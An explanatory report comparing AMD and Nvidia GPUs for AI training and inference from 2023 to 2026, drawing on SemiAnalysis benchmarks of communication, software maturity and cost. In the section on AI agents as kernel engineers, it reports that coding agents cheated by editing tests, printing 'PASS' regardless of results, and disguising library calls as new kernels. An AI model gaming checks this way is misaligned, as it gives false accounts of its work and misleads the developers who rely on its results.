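Two MI300Xs therefore communicate at 64 GB/s, and a group of four at 192 GB/s per chip (SemiAnalysis gives 189). Moving 1 GB from one GPU to another takes at least 16 milliseconds on AMD's server and about 2 on Nvidia's. AMD (2025) labels the 448 GB/s figure "All-to-All" bandwidth in a white paper.

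Software can't remove this limit, but it can reduce its effect. Anthony and colleagues' first approach was to split a calculation across all eight GPUs in a server or not at all. Much existing training software assumes Nvidia's switched layout, so it can run poorly on AMD's server even if it has no bugs.

Within one server, Nvidia was faster in every communication pattern at the message sizes that real training uses. Its switches can also add up the GPUs' results as data passes through, which reduces traffic. Across 32 GPUs in several servers, the MI300X's Ethernet network ran at half the speed of Nvidia's InfiniBand when the GPUs summed their results, and it was two to four times slower in other patterns. Nvidia's own Ethernet product came close to InfiniBand, so Ethernet itself wasn't the problem. SemiAnalysis blamed RCCL, AMD's communication library, and the looser integration between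 AMD's software and other companies' network equipment. The RCCL team had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300Xs, while Nvidia's counterpart team could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s.

### What counted in AMD's favour, and the limits of the test

SemiAnalysis's measurements confirmed that the MI300X had higher memory bandwidth than either Nvidia chip. The rated figures are 5.3 TB/s for the MI300X, 4.8 for the H200 and 3.35 for the H100. Bandwidth is particularly useful for inference, which the benchmark didn't cover.

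An MI300X cluster also cost less to own. In a comparison of clusters with about 16,000 GPUs, nearly 40 percent of the saving over H200s came from the network. The communication tests suggest that some of that saving came from using a slower network. SemiAnalysis concluded that AMD offered less training per dollar than Nvidia with its stable software release, and that this changed with custom development builds. It doesn't say by how much in the free part of the article, and the detailed cost analysis is behind a paywall.

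AMD later published favourable training results of its own. Its *Optimized ROCm Docker for Distributed AI Training* reports that the MI300X was 1.09 times as fast as the H100 at fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B and 1.29 times as fast at training DeepSeek-V2-Lite. AMD again used a specially optimised Docker image, but anyone could download this one ready-made.

SemiAnalysis corrected errors in its test code while benchmarking. It had counted the input embedding as arithmetic, which inflated every chip's score on a given model by the same proportion and so couldn't change the ranking. It had also misused FSDP, which could have affected the chips differently. SemiAnalysis reran all the tests with the corrected code and published the code for its matrix and single-server benchmarks so others could check them.

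A more lasting limitation is that the benchmark measured speed but not how long a model takes to reach a given quality. SemiAnalysis gave AMD's chips larger batches, which use the hardware more efficiently but can make a model need more data to learn as much. SemiAnalysis said this slightly favoured AMD. It also compared the H100 and the MI300X in training on no more than two servers of each, and had no multi-server H200 system, so its view that AMD's deficit grows on large clusters rests on the communication tests.

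### The June 2023 claims after the benchmark

SemiAnalysis seems to have misremembered its earlier verdict. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write that the firm's "first AMD software article" gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. Judging by the dates they give, they mean the December 2024 article, but that article said AMD could compete in training if it invested more in software and testing.

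The benchmark most clearly contradicts the June 2023 claim about ease of use. SemiAnalysis needed workarounds for AMD's stable release on most of its tests, even with far more help than an ordinary customer would get. It had made the original claim about AMD hardware in general, in an article that looked ahead to the MI300X. The claim is defensible if limited to MosaicML's software on the older MI250, where training did run smoothly.

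The "no code changes" claim holds up better, since PyTorch's compatibility layer still let the same models run on both companies' chips. But users had to set environment variables, and some had to manually exclude part of a model from compilation to exceed 150 TFLOP/s. Given that bug and the attention crash, Patel and Nishball seem too optimistic in saying at the MI300X launch that torch.compile worked out of the box for most models.

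SemiAnalysis had also said that AMD was close to matching Nvidia's speed, based on MosaicML's tests, in which AMD hardware ran at 73 to 80 percent of the speed of an A100. In December 2024 it wrote that the MI300X had come within 75 percent of the performance of Nvidia's chips only with help from several AMD teams. The second result is more disappointing, even though the percentages are similar, because the MI300X had a bigger advantage over its Nvidia rivals in its specifications. The gap had begun to narrow as predicted in AMD's development code, but not yet in its stable release.

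AMD's GPUs did get Triton support, as predicted, and the development build included AOTriton, a library of attention kernels written in Triton. But the benchmark casts doubt on whether Triton support would be enough. FlexAttention also relied on Triton's compiler, yet it reached AMD months late because engineers had to make the generated kernels correct and fast on each company's chips.

The June article's caveat about the largest training jobs also stands. The two-server results suggest that SemiAnalysis should have given it more weight.

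## What AMD repaired after 2024, and where Nvidia's lead moved

Lisa Su went through dozens of bug reports with SemiAnalysis's engineers on a call the morning after the December 2024 article. According to Patel and colleagues, AMD had not publicly acknowledged any major software problem in 2024. In April 2025, they reported that the company had made rapid progress since the call.

Many of the early repairs involved testing. AMD added MI300X GPUs to PyTorch's continuous integration (CI) system, including the part that tracks the speed of code compiled with torch.compile. AMD supplied those machines, whereas Meta was paying for the Nvidia ones. AMD also adopted SemiAnalysis's code for its training benchmark.

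PyTorch's compiler was still less reliable on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's. Two years after PyTorch 2.0, AMD passed 77 percent of the torch.compile tests with "dynamic shapes", compared with over 90 percent for Nvidia, so its failure rate was more than twice as high. In these tests the size of the input can change between calls, as the length of a text does, without forcing the compiler to generate new code each time.

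AMD's communication library, RCCL, improved but fell further behind Nvidia's NCCL. RCCL gained a data-transfer protocol called LL128 more than a year after the MI300X entered production, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips supported it from the start. Nvidia was rewriting much of NCCL, and because RCCL is a fork of it, AMD's engineers faced thousands of hours of work to copy the changes. NCCL's lead developer told SemiAnalysis he didn't think Nvidia would help.

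### The limits of Triton

By April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought chipmakers should support Triton but not rely on it alone. Triton's kernels fell short of peak speed on Nvidia's chips and further short on AMD's. OpenAI, which maintains Triton, had little reason to chase the last few percent. Philippe Tillet, Triton's lead maintainer, told a SemiAnalysis event that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] won't come from 10% faster matrix multiplications", but a 10% gain matters much more to a company selling chips.

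Nvidia had meanwhile released several Python kernel languages of its own. CuTe Python gives programmers control over individual threads, for kernels that need the chip's full speed. cuTile works on blocks of numbers, as Triton does, and is meant to reach 98 percent of full speed with a tenth of the programming time. AMD supported Triton and had an experimental language called Wave, but nothing comparable to CuTe Python. By 2025, programmers had more ways to write fast Python kernels on Nvidia's chips than on AMD's, although Patel had expected easier programming to loosen Nvidia's hold on developers.

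### Mixed inference results in May 2025

SemiAnalysis next tested inference, where AMD's extra memory should help most. In *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens each GPU produced and how long each user waited as the number of users grew. They ran chat, summarisation and reasoning tasks on single servers.

The MI325X, an updated MI300X, did best on Llama 3 405B, a large model that depends heavily on memory bandwidth. It generally beat the H200 when both chips ran vLLM, but with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM the H200 produced up to 1.5 times as many tokens on reasoning tasks at similar latency. On DeepSeek V3, the H200 beat the MI300X at every latency and usually beat the MI325X when users needed quick answers. The MI325X offered 20 to 30 percent more performance per dollar on summarisation if users could wait longer.

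Those costs applied to customers who owned the chips. For short-term renters, Nvidia's GPUs were always better value. Over 100 cloud companies offered short rentals of Nvidia GPUs and only a handful offered AMD's, so an MI300X on a one-month contract cost more than $2.50 an hour, about as much as an H200. Chen and colleagues calculated that it needed to cost $1.90 an hour to compete on chat. Better kernels could not directly reduce this part of Nvidia's advantage.

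SemiAnalysis also found that a quarter of the models it checked failed accuracy tests on AMD's chips. AMD had run no nightly accuracy tests on SGLang, an open-source inference engine, until SemiAnalysis raised the issue three weeks earlier. Its overall test coverage on SGLang was less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

AMD's hardware was also late. The MI325X began shipping in volume a quarter after Nvidia's B200, the version of Blackwell for eight-GPU servers, so most buyers skipped the MI325X. The B200 was far faster on the models it could run, but Nvidia's new hardware had software problems too. DeepSeek V3 in FP8 did not yet work properly on the B200 in any of the three main engines.

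### Why one fast server is not enough

By then, the large AI labs had moved to serving models across many servers, using a method that AMD's open software didn't support. The method relies on a language model handling each request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and stores intermediate results in a "KV cache". During decode, it generates one token at a time and rereads the weights and the cache at each step, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this phase. If both phases share a GPU, one user's long prompt can delay everyone else's answers.

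Disaggregated serving puts the phases on separate GPUs, so operators can choose how many to assign to each. But the system then has to move the cache between those GPUs. Shan and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1 produces about 290 MB of cache. At the 341 gigabits per second that AMD's software reached between two MI355X servers in 2026, the transfer takes about 7 milliseconds, which is a short delay provided the software can overlap it with other work.

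A second technique, wide expert parallelism, spreads the parts of a "mixture of experts" model across many GPUs. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, so using 64 GPUs instead of a single eight-GPU server reduces the number on each GPU from 32 to four. This frees memory for more users' caches and lets each expert process more tokens in one matrix multiplication. But at every one of these layers, tokens must be sent to the GPUs that hold their experts and back, so a slow network can cancel the gain. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the output per GPU from this technique on its GB200 NVL72, a rack in which switches connect 72 Blackwell GPUs. AMD's competing chip, the MI355X, came in groups of eight with direct links between each pair.

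A test from April 2026 shows how much this matters. In SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, the MI355X peaked at 2,687 tokens per second per GPU, or 67 percent of the B200's speed on one server. Against the GB200 NVL72, it was 4.7 to 5.3 times slower. The B200 and GB200 use the same generation of GPU, so if the measurements are comparable, the gap splits roughly into two parts:

4.7 to 5.3 ≈ 1.5 (one server) × 3.1 to 3.5 (the rack and its software)

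AMD's engineers had just raised the MI355X's throughput on this model 7.7-fold in 25 days. Even matching the B200 would have left most of the gap to the rack.

### The July 2026 assessment

Shan and colleagues now gave AMD "a great chance of success" if it could speed up production of its new server racks and fix a shortage of GPUs for its own developers. They recalled putting its chances at 0 percent in December 2024.

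They mostly praised single-server performance. AMD had also added stable support for its chips to the official vLLM releases in January 2026, after keeping a separate version. This addressed one of SemiAnalysis's main complaints in December 2024, that good results depended on special builds.

AMD's first public recipes combining disaggregated serving with wide expert parallelism also came only in January 2026, about two years after developers began releasing such software for Nvidia's chips. AMD caught up faster after that, and had disaggregated serving working on the day the MiniMax M3 model came out later that year. Nvidia helped a little in June, when its maintainers accepted AMD's code into NIXL, the library that moves KV caches between GPUs.

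The techniques still didn't combine reliably, and tests that measured only speed would have missed the faults. Before March, DeepSeek-R1 on AMD's disaggregated setup scored above 95 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but near zero when engineers also split the attention work by request. AMD fixed that bug, but another remained in July. With expert parallelism and exactly 64 simultaneous requests, the score fell to about 80 percent, compared with 94 percent at other loads. AMD attributed this to rare numerical cases and declined to prioritise a fix.

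Automated testing had improved, but less than AMD planned. The company had aimed to match 90 percent of Nvidia's "gating" tests on vLLM by its July event. These tests matter most because they stop faulty code from entering the project. According to Shan and colleagues, the work was going well until management took GPUs away from the team.

### New kernels for the MI455X

SemiAnalysis found in 2024 that each pair of AMD GPUs depended on one narrow link to communicate. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, removes this weakness in the Helios rack, which connects 72 of the chips through switches. But the MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X and runs threads in groups of 32 instead of 64, so AMD needs new kernels and has to test both generations.

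In July 2026, PyTorch's support for the chip was still inactive in public releases, and none of the main engines could run wide expert parallelism on it. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, stays much closer to Blackwell, so more of Nvidia's existing software should carry over. But the new AMD design borrows heavily from Nvidia's, and xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* suggests this will make it easier for customers to move their models from Nvidia to AMD.

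### Results on coding-agent traffic

Most earlier inference benchmarks used unrelated prompts of fixed length. In *AgentX* (August 2026), Quilici, Shan and Ibarra introduced a test based on real work with AI coding agents. They recorded sessions by SemiAnalysis staff, replaced the contents with synthetic text, and replayed many sessions at once for an hour. The median request contained 142,000 input tokens and produced 444 output tokens. Most of the input repeated earlier parts of the session, so a server that kept the KV cache could skip nearly all the prefill.

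AMD's inference engine, ATOM, was originally bad at reusing cached input. On one test, it reused only 5.6 percent of the input because it repeatedly found the right cache entries but rejected them for lacking a small piece of recent state. After AMD's engineers made ATOM retain some of that state, reuse rose to 96 percent.

The results varied enormously by model and software.

| Model | AMD software | MI355X compared with Nvidia |
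|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang | Up to 5 times the cost per token at 150 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM | Better value than the GB300 NVL72 on part of the range |
| Kimi K3 | ATOM | Better value than the GB300 NVL72 with vLLM at latencies of 40 to 60 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang | Level with the B200 on vLLM until 21 August, then behind |
| Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang | Behind by a factor of more than 20 at 90 tokens per second per user |

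The GB300 NVL72 is an upgraded version of the GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calculates that, for GLM 5.3 running on SGLang at that speed, Nvidia would be cheaper per token even if AMD gave its chips away. If AMD's cost per token is five times Nvidia's, this is true whenever power, hosting and other running costs make up more than a fifth of the total cost of AMD's system. But ratios this large depend on the speed per user at which the systems are compared. A system near its maximum speed can serve very few people at once, so a rival that can run faster looks many times better.

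AMD's win on GLM 5.3 should be read with similar caution, because it relies on an experimental measure that divides output tokens by the total time to answer. For example, a system that generates 444 tokens at 50 per second after a five-second wait scores 32 tokens per second. This seems a sensible way to measure what a user experiences, but SemiAnalysis recommends checking the waiting time and generation speed separately.

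The bigger question is whether ATOM should count, since Quilici and colleagues say that most AI labs don't want to use it in production because it lacks too many features. They name one small advertising unit at Alibaba as an exception. Like the development build in December 2024, ATOM shows what AMD's hardware can do, but most customers would get the performance measured with SGLang and vLLM. It would be unfair to exclude ATOM and still count TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's equivalent, but Nvidia's largest leads in the table came when both companies' hardware ran SGLang.

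AMD's results on MiniMax M3 show the risk of tuning for a benchmark. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on this model using ATOM. On the coding-agent test a month later, Nvidia was far ahead. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's management for rewarding work on short, single requests. AMD has since published gains over its own earlier performance. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), by AMD and a partner, reports 3.14 times the release-day throughput for MiniMax M3 in one setup. In *Posts by Chun Fang*, AMD's Fang describes using AgentX to raise peak throughput on GLM-5.2 by 72 percent.

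A test from outside SemiAnalysis produced results more favorable to AMD. In July 2026, Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) put the MI355X 30 percent ahead of the B200 on GPT-OSS-120B and 27 percent ahead on Qwen3-Next-80B. On Kimi K2.6, the MI355X ran at 86 percent of the B200's speed at low to moderate load but was faster at high load. TensorWave, the AMD-backed cloud company, supplied the AMD chips, according to the accompanying report, Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026). The test used eight-GPU servers, where AMD is strongest, so its results don't contradict the larger gaps at rack scale. On-demand prices for the AMD chips were about 40 percent lower, a marked change from the rental market of 2025.

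### AI agents as kernel engineers

Part of Nvidia's advantage is years of engineering work, which AI agents could make much cheaper to reproduce. Shan and colleagues describe giving an agent access to a test server, asking it to get a new model running, and letting it find and fix errors in the inference engine. They say their team of "2.5 engineers" could not have worked this fast three to six months earlier. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said he had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware.

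AMD has built tools for the same purpose. One of them, Hyperloom, finds the slowest kernels in a running model and assigns agents to rewrite them, then keeps a new version only if the whole system gets faster. One rewrite improved overall performance on the MI355X by about 22 percent. Progress on the grouped matrix multiplications used in mixture-of-experts models stalled at around 10 percent.

The agents also cheat, so AMD's developers had to stop them from editing the tests, printing "PASS" regardless of the result, or passing off a call to an existing library as a new kernel. Reliable results therefore require running the code on real chips, and AMD is short of them. An engineer who once needed a couple of servers may now direct dozens of agents that each need GPUs. Shan and colleagues expected AMD to add about 8,000 GPUs for internal use during 2026, but said it would still have less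 than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity.

AMD's open-source compiler and kernels give it an advantage with agents, which can read and change more of its code than of Nvidia's closed libraries. But Nvidia can use agents too, and it has far more hardware to test their work on. Agents seem likely to make AMD's smaller engineering staff less of a problem and its shortage of test machines more of one.

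### What the orders say about the software

AMD's customer list looked much stronger by mid-2026. Anthropic had announced plans to deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. Microsoft had ordered the MI455X. It had skipped the previous two generations, which Shan and colleagues attribute to the MI300X's unreliable memory and poor software. OpenAI and Meta were also buying.

The OpenAI and Meta orders are weak evidence that AMD's software is good, because both companies receive rights to AMD shares as they buy chips and could tolerate many bugs in return. Shan and colleagues estimate that if AMD's share price reaches $600 and the companies buy enough, the shares would be worth about 105 percent of the chips' price. Also, most of Meta's order is for a cut-down chip for recommendation systems, and Shan and colleagues say Meta's language-model lab has no interest in that chip.

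Still, a rebate can't make up for software that is too slow, as the GLM 5.3 calculation shows. Large buyers also have to find scarce power and data-centre space for the chips. Microsoft's return is more informative because it had already rejected AMD once, although Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of those racks. Anthropic's order is harder to judge because Shan and colleagues focus on OpenAI and Meta when describing the rebates but mention Anthropic in the same context elsewhere. All four companies can afford engineers to fix problems that a smaller customer couldn't, so their orders are weak evidence of ease of use.

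In November 2026, Su said that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). She described the early performance as "very strong". SemiAnalysis had predicted a delay of almost a year for large deployments, which AMD denied, according to Wccftech's *The Race for the Best AI Infrastructure Heats Up*. SemiAnalysis planned to add the MI455X to AgentX by the end of the year.
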